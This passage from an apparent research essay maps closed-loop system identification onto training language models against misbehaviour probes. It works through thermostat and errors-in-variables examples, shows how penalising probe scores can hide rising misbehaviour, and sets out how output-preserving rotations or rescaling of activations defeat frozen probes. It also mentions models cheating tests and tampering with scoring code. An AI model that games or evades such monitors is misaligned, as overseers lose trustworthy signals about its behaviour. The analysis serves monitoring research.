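r_m(t) = [r(t), r(t−1), …, r(t−m+1)]ᵀ

The signal is persistently exciting of order m if the matrix

R_m = lim (1/N) · Σ r_m(t)·r_m(t)ᵀ

is positive definite, where the sum runs over t = 1 to N and N goes to infinity. Positive definite means that xᵀ·R_m·x is greater than zero for every vector x other than zero. That product is the long-run average of the square of x₁·r(t) + x₂·r(t−1) + … + x_m·r(t−m+1). So the definition requires that no fixed weighted sum of m consecutive values vanishes throughout the experiment, except the trivial one with all weights zero.

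| Outside signal | Weighted sum that is always zero | Highest order |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, not zero | r(t) − r(t−1) | 1 |
| Sine wave of frequency ω | r(t) − 2cos(ω)·r(t−1) + r(t−2) | 2 |
| White noise | none | no limit |

The order is also a count of frequencies. In *Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification*, Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković define a signal as sufficiently rich of degree n if its spectrum is nonzero at n or more distinct frequencies between −π and π. A sine wave has order 2 because its spectrum has peaks at ω and −ω. A constant plus a sine wave has order 3, and a sum of three sine waves with different frequencies normally has order 6.

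Gustavsson and colleagues prove that a system with a delay in its loop is identifiable under any linear feedback if it has as many independent outside signals as inputs, each persistently exciting of every finite order. Under these conditions the direct method works with any model structure that can describe the system, just as it would in open loop. A particular small model usually needs much less excitation than this general result requires.

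When the output's variance is limited, an experiment with feedback can give more precise estimates than any open-loop experiment. Gustavsson and colleagues found this in their analysis of a first-order system, except in a special case where an open-loop input could do as well. Some engineers had believed that closed-loop experiments would give poor estimates in practice even when the system was identifiable. Gustavsson and colleagues object that comparing them with open-loop experiments is often unfair, because open-loop experiments often let the output vary much more.

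Experiments on a 255,000-ton supertanker in the Indian Ocean also tested this by estimating how the ship's heading responded to the rudder. One ran for 78 minutes without feedback (open loop), and another ran for 59 minutes under a simple autopilot, with an extra rudder signal to ensure identifiability. The variance of the heading under the autopilot was only a quarter of its open-loop value, yet the two models were similar and about equally accurate. These were two runs on one ship, but they show that feedback need not ruin an experiment with enough variation from outside the loop.

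### When noise alone is enough

Sometimes the system's own disturbances can supply all the excitation, with one fixed controller and no outside signal. Suppose the thermostat is slow and responds to the previous reading instead of the current one, so that u(t) = −0.4·y(t−1). The draughty room then follows

y(t) = 0.8·y(t−1) − 0.2·y(t−2) + e(t)

and the sealed room follows

y(t) = 1.0·y(t−1) − 0.4·y(t−2) + e(t)

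The records now determine two coefficients instead of one, which is enough to find both a and b. With the faster thermostat, last step's power was always an exact multiple of last step's temperature, so nobody could separate their effects. With the slower thermostat, last step's power depends on the temperature two steps ago, so it is no longer an exact multiple of last step's temperature.

Controllers with more memory can separate more unknowns. Suppose the model uses n_a past outputs and n_b past inputs, while the controller looks back c_y steps at the output and c_u steps at its own earlier decisions. For a common type of model called ARMAX, which also allows the noise to linger, noise alone is enough if and only if

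c_y ≥ n_a or c_u ≥ n_b

apart from exceptional cases where parts of the model cancel. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, had already derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a fixed, noise-free controller with no outside signal. In the version that Gustavsson and colleagues give, extra delay in the system counts towards the controller's memory.

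Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, in *Identification and the information matrix*, worked out what to do when the controller falls short. The outside signal then needs an order of at least

min(n_a − c_y, n_b − c_u)

which is exactly the amount by which the controller misses the condition. Almost any signal of that order will do, though a few unlucky frequencies fail.

The ordinary thermostat has c_y = c_u = 0, and the room has n_a = n_b = 1, so the shortfall is one. A constant signal has order 1, so it should suffice even though it never varies. If someone sets the thermostat one degree higher and leaves it there, so that u(t) = −0.4·(y(t) − 1), the draughty room settles at an average of 0.5 degrees above its old normal and the sealed room at 1 degree above. The engineer can tell the rooms apart because the old normal is known. If the model had an unknown constant term for the weather, a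 constant signal would no longer be enough.

Gevers and colleagues checked their conditions in simulated experiments of 100,000 samples each. They computed the rank of the information matrix, which equals the number of parameters when the data determine all of them. Both controllers used the current output and their own previous decision (c_u = 1). The controller with more memory also used the previous output (c_y = 1), while the simpler one did not (c_y = 0).

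| Controller | Outside signal | Parameters in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| More memory | None | 4 | 4 |
| Simpler | Constant | 4 | 4 |
| Simpler | Constant | 6 | 5 |
| Simpler | Sine wave | 6 | 6 |

The simulated system was the same in every row, but adding two unnecessary parameters to the model made the constant signal inadequate. An engineer who chooses a flexible model to be safe therefore needs a more varied experiment.

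The experiment also has to provide more excitation when the engineer assumes less about the noise. For an output-error model, which treats the noise on the output as white, Gevers and colleagues find that any nonzero controller is enough. For a Box–Jenkins model, which describes the noise separately from the system, the controller needs one extra step of memory for each past value in the noise model's own feedback.

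Gustavsson and colleagues warn that an engineer cannot confirm from the data afterwards that the condition held, because the condition depends on the true order of the system. For example, the slow thermostat's records from the draughty room follow y(t) = 0.8·y(t−1) − 0.2·y(t−2) + e(t). A room with a broken heater could follow the same equation if its temperature naturally depended on the two previous readings. The thermostat would make the same decisions, so the records of power would also match. The engineer can conclude that the heater works only by assuming that, without heating, the room's temperature would depend on just one previous reading. Noise alone is therefore a weaker basis for identification than an outside signal, which would change the power without the temperature changing first.

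*Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, by Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, proves that noise alone can be enough to identify a system with several inputs under feedback, without exciting any reference signal (set point). This holds if the chosen model structure contains the true system and c_min > k_max, where c_min measures the memory of the controller's least complex part and k_max is the highest degree in the polynomials that describe how two candidate models can differ. Many engineers had believed that they had to excite every reference signal. That belief came from 1970s results about strong identifiability, which requires success with every model structure that can represent the system, whereas in practice an engineer chooses one.

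They also simulated a system with two inputs and two outputs, exciting only one of the two references. They designed the signal to keep the total variance of the parameter estimates, scaled by the number of readings, at or below 1. Over 500 simulations of 1,000 readings each, the scaled variance was 1.047, so exciting a single reference came very close to meeting the target.

Noise is still not a good substitute for a test signal. Mišković, Karimi and colleagues note in *Closed-loop Identification of Multivariable Systems* that an engineer who relies on noise alone may need an unreasonably long record to reach the desired accuracy. For the class of systems they studied, exciting every reference never made the estimates less accurate and usually improved them. However, they give a practical reason to leave some references alone, which is that varying a reference that sets the quality of a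 factory's product makes the product uneven.

### When the input is also measured with noise

So far, the engineer has known the heater's power exactly. Suppose the power meter is noisy too, so that both records contain errors:

recorded power = u₀ + meter noise

recorded temperature = b·u₀ + thermometer noise

Here u₀ is the true power. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. It can defeat identification even without feedback, so leave the thermostat out for now and assume that the true power and both noises are unrelated, independent from one reading to the next, and normally distributed around zero. The variances and covariance of the records then contain all the information there is:

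var(u) = V + λ_u

cov(u, y) = b·V

var(y) = b²·V + λ_y

V is the variance of the true power, and λ_u and λ_y are the variances of the two noises. There are three equations and four unknowns. If the records give var(u) = 2, cov(u, y) = 2 and var(y) = 4, then all of these solutions fit perfectly:

| Heater's effect b | True power variance V | Meter noise λ_u | Thermometer noise λ_y |
|---|---|---|---|
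| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The data narrow b to between 1 and 2, since any other value would require a negative variance. Every value in that range fits the data equally well. Least squares gives 1, which is correct only if the power meter is perfect.

Söderström shows in *Why are errors-in-variables problems often tricky?* that the problem persists in systems with memory. When the data are normally distributed, data from one experiment do not determine a unique solution unless the engineer adds structural assumptions about the system, the noises or the true input, which the same data cannot verify. Assumptions about the noise and the input can then determine the answer, whereas in ordinary identification, where the engineer knows the input exactly, they usually affect only the accuracy of the estimate.

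For example, an engineer might assume a ratio between the two noise variances. The records above give b = 1.62 if the meter and the thermometer are equally noisy, and b = 1.24 if the thermometer's noise variance is four times the meter's. Both solutions fit the records perfectly, so the engineer must learn the ratio some other way, perhaps by testing the instruments separately. Söderström shows that a correct ratio is enough even for a method that treats every true input value as an unknown, which makes the number of unknowns grow with the data.

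In a system with memory, it can help to assume that both measurement noises are white while the true input is not. White noise affects the variance of a record but not the covariance between readings at different times, so those covariances reflect the system alone. Söderström describes consistent methods based on this idea but considers the assumption somewhat restrictive, because the output noise may also have to account for disturbances inside the system and errors in the model, which are likely to persist from one reading to the next.

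Repeating the experiment requires less knowledge of the noise. If the true power follows the same pattern in two runs and the measurement noises are independent, the covariance between the two power records is V. In the example, a covariance of 1.6 would give b = 2/1.6 = 1.25. Söderström notes that this method uses one run as an instrumental variable for the other. A periodic input can provide the repetitions within a single run.

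When the thermostat reads the noisy thermometer, the noise changes the true power differently in each run, so feedback prevents an exact repetition. But runs that use the same sequence of dial settings still share the variation that came from the dial. Because the noise in one run is unrelated to anything in the other, b equals the covariance between one run's power and the other run's temperature, divided by the covariance between the two runs' power. If nobody moves the dial, the runs share no variation, and both covariances are zero.

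## A model of training that includes the probe's errors

A probe's score is s = m + e, where m is the true amount of misbehaviour in a rollout and e is the probe's error. The noisy power reading has the same form. Wehner and Fritz connect the worry about training on such scores with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure may stop being reliable once it becomes a target. Simple algebra can show how a penalty on s divides its pressure between m and e.

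The mapping from control engineering below is newly derived and the examples are invented, so neither comes from published results. The rule for how reinforcement learning reweights rollouts is standard.

### From the thermostat to the probe

| In the heated room | In training against a probe |
|---|---|
| System: the room and its heater | The language model |
| Input: the heater's power | The training pressure on each rollout |
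| Output: the temperature reading | The score, s |
| Noise: weather and sensor error | The probe error, e |
| Controller: the thermostat's rule | The reward rule |

A reward rule that subtracts λ·s lowers a rollout's reward when the score is high, whether misbehaviour (m) or the probe's error (e) raised it, just as a thermostat cuts the power whether the heater or the weather raised the reading. If m and e are independent, the covariance between the penalty term −λ·s and the probe error is −λ·var(e). The same kind of correlation between input and noise biased the heater estimate.

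The developer wants to know the average of m, rather than the effect of an input as the engineer does. The developer uses the average of s to estimate it, so the bias is the average of e.

### How training reweights rollouts

When reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Training starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If two responses differ in reward by β, the better one becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before.

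*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the formula by writing the objective as a sum over responses, requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, and setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. This gives log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and taking exponentials of both sides completes the proof.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, and finds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief and the exponential factor as evidence. On that reading, a low probe score counts equally in a response's favour whether or not the score is accurate.

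Real training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that algorithms such as GRPO optimise substitutes for the exact objective. The examples below assume the exact formula and measure reward in units of β, so β = 1.

### Misbehaviour can rise while the score falls

Suppose that before training, m and e are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The task reward is c·m + g, where g covers everything unrelated to misbehaviour or the probe, such as the quality of honest work. c is positive when misbehaviour increases the reward, for example when a model passes a test by cheating.

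Developers can create a positive c without meaning to. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) gave a small Qwen model arithmetic questions along with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The model came to follow almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs when 50% of the suggestions were right, and in two of three runs at both 75% and 90%.

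Subtracting the probe penalty gives a total reward of

c·m + g − λ·s = (c − λ)·m − λ·e + g

The exponential of a sum is a product, so training reweights m, e and g separately and they stay independent. Multiplying a normal distribution with variance v by exp(t·x) moves its mean by t·v and leaves its variance alone, because −x²/(2v) + t·x equals −(x − t·v)²/(2v) plus a constant. Therefore

change in average m = (c − λ)·var(m)

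change in average e = −λ·var(e)

If c = 1.2, λ = 1 and both variances are 1, average misbehaviour rises by 0.2 and the average error falls by 1. The average score therefore falls by 0.8, so a developer who saw only the score would think the model had improved.

| Penalty weight λ | Change in misbehaviour | Change in probe error | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
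| 1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −2.8 |

The penalty is still worth having in this example, because without it misbehaviour would have risen by 1.2 instead of 0.2. The penalty also lowers the probe's error by 1, so the score is 2 points lower than it would have been without the penalty. In general, the penalty's effect on the score divides between misbehaviour and error in proportion to their variances.

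Misbehaviour falls only if λ is greater than c, but the score starts to fall once λ exceeds c·R, where R = var(m)/(var(m) + var(e)) is the share of the score's variance that comes from real misbehaviour. Between those two values, the score falls even though misbehaviour does not. If c = 1.2, this range runs from 0.6 to 1.2 when R is 0.5, and from 1.08 to 1.2 when R is 0.9. A more accurate probe narrows the range considerably, but only a perfect probe would eliminate it.

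These shifts are a special case of a result that Soubki and colleagues derive for any trait, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let T be the average level of a trait, s here its score on any rollout, and ω a rollout's new probability divided by its old one. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω·Δs

The covariance measures selection, the effect of making some rollouts more common than others. The other term, transmission, measures how much the same text's score changes when the model changes. The formulas for m and e give the selection term for each part of the score.

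Soubki and colleagues tested the selection term on 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while training the model on school mathematics. They read the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, so the same text always got the same score. The predicted and measured changes between training steps had a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence for the accounting, but no feature was part of the reward, so the experiment did not test what a probe penalty does. To remedy unwanted traits, the researchers suggest subtracting a multiple of the trait's score from the reward. This is the reward rule analysed here, and it would also select for the scorer's errors.

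Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Ranking survives but the threshold fails

In the normal example, training shifts the distribution of m and e without changing its shape. With c = 1.2, λ = 1 and unit variances, the worse of two random rollouts gets the higher score 75% of the time, both before and after training.

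A fixed threshold does much worse. Suppose the developer sets it at 1.64, so that before training it catches 64% of rollouts with m = 2 and falsely flags 5% of those with m = 0. After training, a rollout with any given amount of misbehaviour scores 1 point lower on average, so the same threshold catches only 26% of rollouts with m = 2 and falsely flags only 0.4% of those with m = 0. The share of all rollouts that the probe flags drops from 12% to 4%, even though average misbehaviour has risen.

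Lowering the threshold by 1 would restore both rates, but the scores fell by 0.8, so a developer could not determine the right correction from the scores.

### When the ranking fails too

Assuming independent normal errors is optimistic, because it makes the probe equally unreliable on every kind of misbehaviour, while a real probe may consistently miss some kinds.

Suppose that 10,000 rollouts in a million are bad. The probe flags 9,900 of them and no good ones. The other 100 bad rollouts belong to a distinct type whose scores look just like those of good rollouts. Misbehaviour brings no extra task reward. A fixed penalty of 6.9 for each flag makes flagged rollouts exp(6.9), or about 1,000, times rarer relative to good ones.

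For every 990,000 good rollouts, about 10 bad ones that the probe flags remain, along with all 100 that it misses. Misbehaviour has fallen about 91-fold, but the probe now catches only 10 of the 110 remaining bad rollouts, so its recall has dropped from 99% to about 9%. Its AUROC has also dropped, from 0.995 to about 0.55, so choosing a different threshold would not fix the problem.

| Flagged rollouts become rarer by | Misbehaviour falls by | Recall afterwards | AUROC afterwards |
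|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 times | 91% | 0.95 |
| 100 times | 50 times | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 times | 91 times | 9% | 0.55 |
| 10,000 times | 99 times | 1% | 0.50 |

Most of the reduction in misbehaviour comes from the early increases in pressure. Raising the pressure from 100 to 1,000 roughly halves the remaining misbehaviour but leaves the probe nearly useless as a monitor. Raising it to 10,000 reduces misbehaviour almost no further. However strong the penalty, misbehaviour can't fall by more than a factor of 1/(1 − recall), where recall is measured before training. That limit is 100 for this probe, but would be only about 8 for a probe with 88% recall, the highest figure Wong and colleagues measured on their coding task.

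The number of flags exaggerates the improvement, since it falls 1,000-fold while misbehaviour falls 91-fold. It can also fall while misbehaviour rises. For example, misbehaviour might earn enough task reward to make every type of bad rollout 100 times more common, before the same penalty is applied. Relative to good rollouts, those the probe flags would then become 10 times rarer and those it misses 100 times more common. Total misbehaviour would end up about 10% higher than at the start, with a tenth as many flags.

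Ranking still worked in the normal example because training did not change the mixture of errors around the average. Here, training changes which kind of misbehaviour is most common. Most real probes probably fall between these two examples, with errors that vary by type of misbehaviour but no type that they always miss.

### Two probes with identical records

Scores alone can determine only the sum of m and e. If a given m and e fit the recorded scores, so do m + δ and e − δ for any number δ. Scoring more rollouts makes the average score more precise but doesn't separate m from e.

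For the two rooms in the previous section, changing the thermostat's gain settled the question. A developer might hope to do the same by training several models with different penalty weights. In the normal example, this fails. Compare two probes:

- The noisy probe has var(m) = 1 and var(e) = 1, on a task where c = 1.2.
- The accurate probe has var(m) = 1.8 and var(e) = 0.2, on a task where c = 0.67.

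| Penalty weight λ | Change in score, either probe | Change in misbehaviour, noisy probe | Change in misbehaviour, accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −2.8 | −0.8 | −2.4 |

The scores agree at every λ, but at λ = 1 misbehaviour has risen in one case and fallen in the other.

Records of the task reward don't help either, because g is also unknown. Before training, the records supply three facts:

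var(s) = var(m) + var(e)

cov(task reward, s) = c·var(m)

var(task reward) = c²·var(m) + var(g)

The four unknowns are c and the three variances. This is the errors-in-variables problem again, with the score in place of the power reading and the task reward in place of the temperature. If the task reward has a variance of 2, the noisy probe fits with var(g) = 0.56 and the accurate one with var(g) = 1.2.

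Changing λ adds no information because the reward rule uses only the score and the task reward. If two explanations predict the same joint distribution of score and task reward before training, they will also predict the same one after any reweighting based on those two quantities, whatever the distribution's shape. The thermostat was different because the room's response to the power depended on a and b separately.

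With labels from before training, we could calculate var(m) and var(e), which would distinguish the two probes and let us predict the change in misbehaviour from the formulas. But this prediction assumes that the errors are normally distributed, the reweighting is exact and the probe is stable, and we can't confirm all of these assumptions from the scores.

### Why a delay does not help

Training has a built-in delay because each update comes after the probe has scored the rollouts. In the heater example, a one-step delay removed the bias when each disturbance was unrelated to the last, but not when the weather persisted from one step to the next.

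A frozen probe repeats its errors as long as the model's encoding stays the same, because it gives the same text the same score every time. When the probe underrates a certain kind of rollout, the update makes that kind more common, and the probe underrates it again at the next step. Waiting ten steps before each update, or scoring each rollout twice and averaging the scores, would not change where training ends up.

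To see what protection fresh noise would give, split the error into a persistent part p, which belongs to the text, and a fresh part f, which is drawn anew at each reading. A rollout with a lucky f gets a boost, but similar rollouts have average luck next time. Over many rollouts the luck cancels, so only the persistent part shifts:

change in average e = −λ·var(p)

If the error had variance 1 and half of that variance were fresh, the error would fall by 0.5 instead of 1 at λ = 1. When a probe reads deterministic activations, the only fresh error comes from tiny numerical differences.

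### The same words from different activations

So far, we have assumed that training changes the probe's scores only by changing the text. The transmission term accounts for changes in how the model encodes the same text. Some changes to a model's weights alter its activations without changing any of its outputs, so they add nothing to the KL penalty.

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the layers pass information through a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. An orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. If we multiply everything the model writes to the stream by Q, and build the reverse operation, Qᵀ, into every matrix that reads from it, each layer receives what it received before, and the model produces the same words with the same probabilities. But a frozen probe now computes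 w·(Q·h) + b instead of w·h + b.

The simplest case flips the sign of every activation. The score becomes −w·h + b, which reverses the ranking of the rollouts, so a perfect AUROC of 1 becomes 0. The activations still contain the information, since a probe with weights −w would recover the original scores exactly.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that this works for transformers whose blocks are connected by RMSNorm, a common normalisation step that rescales each vector to a standard length. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after the rescaling gives the same result. They used this property to compress models by rotating the activations and then deleting the dimensions that mattered least.

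Without normalisation, any invertible matrix A could replace Q, as long as later layers applied its inverse, but RMSNorm prevents this. Take two activations, (3, 4) and (4, 3), both of length 5. Suppose A stretches the first coordinate tenfold and normalisation then scales each vector to length 1. Undoing the stretch gives vectors of length 0.165 and 0.125 instead of 1. Their directions are right, but they are too short by different amounts, so no fixed correction restores both. *DOTResize* (2025), which compresses models, notes the same restriction and works around it by splitting A into a rotation and a remainder that it handles elsewhere.

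LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, also subtracts the average of a vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so not every rotation works. But rotations that leave that direction unchanged can still mix all the others, of which there are usually thousands. Ashkboos and colleagues show how to rewrite a LayerNorm model in an equivalent RMSNorm form, after which any rotation works.

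Normalisation also lets a model rescale its activations. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that multiplying all of RMSNorm's inputs by the same positive number doesn't change its output. A model could therefore halve every activation in the residual stream with essentially no effect on its words. This would halve every score from a probe with b = 0. The scores would stay in the same order but a fixed threshold would fail, as in the normal example, though here the text wouldn't have changed. The rescaling wouldn't affect a probe that read the activations after normalisation.

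Re-encoding is therefore possible, but whether training will produce it depends on how the probe's score is used. If the score is part of the loss, gradients through the probe act directly on h. If it is only part of the reward, the update changes the probabilities of responses, so the reward produces no gradient toward a re-encoding that leaves all those probabilities unchanged. The encoding may still drift as a side effect of other learning.

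Moving a probe from the loss to the reward therefore removes the direct pressure to re-encode, but training still selects text that the probe underrates. The reweighting formula applies only when the probe is in the reward. It is simplest when the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, because the transmission term is then zero.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An engineer who identifies a heater assumes that b stays constant throughout the experiment. Training changes the model, so c and the variances may change too. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, the features that were associated with reward at the start generally rose and then levelled off after three to five steps, while the model's answers kept improving. A forecast that assumed a constant c would have missed this. Soubki and colleagues present the Price equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints,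 and say that a forecast would need further assumptions. Constant variances and a constant c are such assumptions, and are probably reasonable only for short runs.

The exact formula also assumes that training can reinforce any possible response, however rare. In practice, training can reinforce only the responses it samples. Wong and colleagues' coding run sampled 102,400 rollouts. A type of misbehaviour that starts at one rollout in 10,000 would appear about ten times in that run, even if it never became more common. One that starts at one in 10 million would probably never appear, in which case the reward could not favour it.

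The opposite error is also possible, because neural networks generalise. Reweighting takes probability from flagged rollouts and spreads it proportionally across all the others, most of which are good. Gradient descent may instead move a model to a similar behaviour that the detector misses. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example with models instead of rollouts. A developer's training ideas produce misaligned models 90% of the time, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries a random idea and the resulting model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. But suppose every misaligned model that fails is close to another misaligned model that passes, and the developer adds a training penalty for failing the test. The essay argues that training would probably move failing models to those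 nearby models, so that a model that passes would have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. The essay acknowledges that this depends on the path of training and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

In the example with a blind spot, if training turned just a tenth of the 9,900 flagged rollouts into the missed type and made the rest 1,000 times rarer, misbehaviour would fall 9-fold instead of 91-fold. The probe's recall would end up below 1%.

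A harder problem is that nobody may be able to observe m. A second, accurate thermometer can reveal the first one's error, but there may be no accurate instrument for deception. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that intentional misalignment depends on the relationship between a text and the agent that produced it. The same wrong answer may be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Other cases are much clearer, such as when an agent tampers with the code that scores it and can later report that it knew this was against the rules.

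This also weakens the assumption that only the probe's reading of a text can change. Soubki and colleagues treat sycophancy as a fixed property of the text, which seems right for following a hint. But if a model learns during training that a claim is false, a sentence asserting that claim can change from a mistake to a lie. Then m has its own transmission term, and labels collected before training no longer give the right value of m, even for identical text.

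Finally, a capable model might react to the probe's purpose, whereas the weather doesn't react to the thermostat's. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate one phrase. If she stops strangers in the street, the first to succeed will probably speak French. If she announces the test on a poster beforehand, people who speak no French can look the phrase up, so passing is no longer good evidence that someone speaks French.

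The shifts derived above would occur even in a model that had no information about the probe, because selection alone produces them. A model that could detect when its probe scores affected its reward would add a difficulty, since the probe's error would then depend on the reward rule as well as the text. An engineer can inject a random signal and assume that it won't affect the weather, but a developer who varies the reward at random would have to check that the model had not detected the variation.

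## Probes that go stale without any feedback

A probe can become less accurate even when it plays no part in training, because further training may change the activations it reads. So if a frozen probe does badly after a run that used its score as a reward, the cause may be the feedback or other changes that training made to the model.

Wong and colleagues measure such changes as representation drift. They use the probe to score the same text twice, once on the trained model's activations and once on the original model's, and subtract the second score from the first. The average difference over the trained model's rollouts is the transmission term from the Price equation. A negative value means training has lowered the score of the same text. The measure excludes mistakes the probe already made on the original model.

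Drift alone doesn't reveal its cause. To find that, a developer needs a comparison run with the same model, data and task reward, but without the probe in the training signal. Then

effect of the feedback = drift with the probe in the signal − drift without it

The developer should measure both on the same texts, since the two runs will probably produce different responses, and should repeat the runs with several random seeds. Even then, the difference includes every way the probe can affect the model, such as by changing the responses the model learns from.

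### Monitors after routine updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is a large test of probes that had no influence on training. Duan fitted linear probes to two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze the probes, and tested them again after twelve kinds of model update. Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights in fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. With four detection tasks, six layers and five probes for each combination, this gave 2,520 usable cases.

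| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is too wide to be chance, and it appears in both models. The 1,680 fine-tuned cases all come from eight trained adapters, four for each model, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be with that many independent cases.

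The damage also depended on what the probe detected. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe that separates requests a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. This last probe held up best even though one of the adapters trained the models on refusals, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily degrade the probe for it.

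AUROC can understate the losses. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Most of these probes also read the last token of the prompt, whereas a probe used in training usually reads the response. In a check on 12 cases, Duan found that response probes lost 0.082 in AUROC and prompt probes lost 0.030.

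Most of the information the old probes no longer detected was still in the updated models. Duan fitted new probes to these models in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

Fitting a new probe normally requires labelled examples. A cheaper repair translates the new activations back into the old ones. Run the same unlabelled texts through both versions of the model, and call the old activation of a text h and the new one h′. Then find the matrix A and the vector c that make

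h ≈ A·h′ + c

as accurate as possible over all the texts. This is an affine map, meaning a linear transformation plus a shift. The old probe can now score the translated activations:

w·(A·h′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is also a linear probe, with weights Aᵀw. Its labels, in effect, come from the old probe, along with any errors in them.

Duan tried this kind of repair on 216 cases. In 105 of them the probe had not degraded enough to need it, and realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111. To count as repaired, a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70, but the actual recoveries were much better. The probes for personal information, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Shuffling the pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching each text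 to itself.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found faster decay in models that were still training. In all six pairs tested, frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. An affine map restored their performance in all nine cases where Dingeto tried it. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and full recovery also required a non-rotational change along 16 to 64 independent directions. The output-preserving rotations described earlier can therefore explain at most part of the decay.

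In one case from the same experiments, realignment could not restore probe accuracy. When Dingeto trained models to make their activations resemble a reconstruction of those activations, even freshly fitted probes lost accuracy, although the models still predicted text as well as before. Fitting a new probe is therefore a good first test when an old one fails. If the new probe works, the old one was out of date. If it also fails, the information may be gone, or at least no longer readable by a probe of that kind.

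Another approach is to build a probe that doesn't depend on the model's coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed reference texts, called anchors. Rotating all the activations or doubling their length doesn't change these angles. When fitted and tested on the same model, such a probe detected unsafe responses to one set of prompts with an AUROC of 0.949, slightly below the 0.965 of a standard probe. However, Bakker and Louizos report that anchored probes remain more reliable after model updates. They can still degrade, because adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles.

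### How far ordinary reinforcement learning moves the activations

Developers would most often use a probe's score in reinforcement learning, so it matters how much drift this training causes when the score isn't used. Measurements of that drift differ considerably.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics for 600 steps. They analysed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a few active features from a large dictionary. They fitted one dictionary to all the checkpoints, so each feature refers to the same direction throughout. To measure how much the active features changed from before training, they divided the number active both before and after by the number active at either point. This overlap fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. For two sets of equal size, that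 means about 83% of the features in each set are shared.

The changes were small and mostly near the output. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that grew stronger mainly marked formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 steps. Du and colleagues did not test a probe, but if a late-layer probe's direction overlapped with these features, its scores could change just because the model had learned to format its answers differently.

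Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a much larger change between Qwen3-0.6B and a public version of it trained with GRPO on school mathematics. Nabi located the direction that separates reasoning questions from factual ones in each model, then took the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine averaged 0.45 over 28 layers, an angle of about 63°, and the lowest value was 0.17. Probes fitted separately to each model still had an AUROC of 1.0, but that doesn't measure how well the old probe would have worked on the new model.

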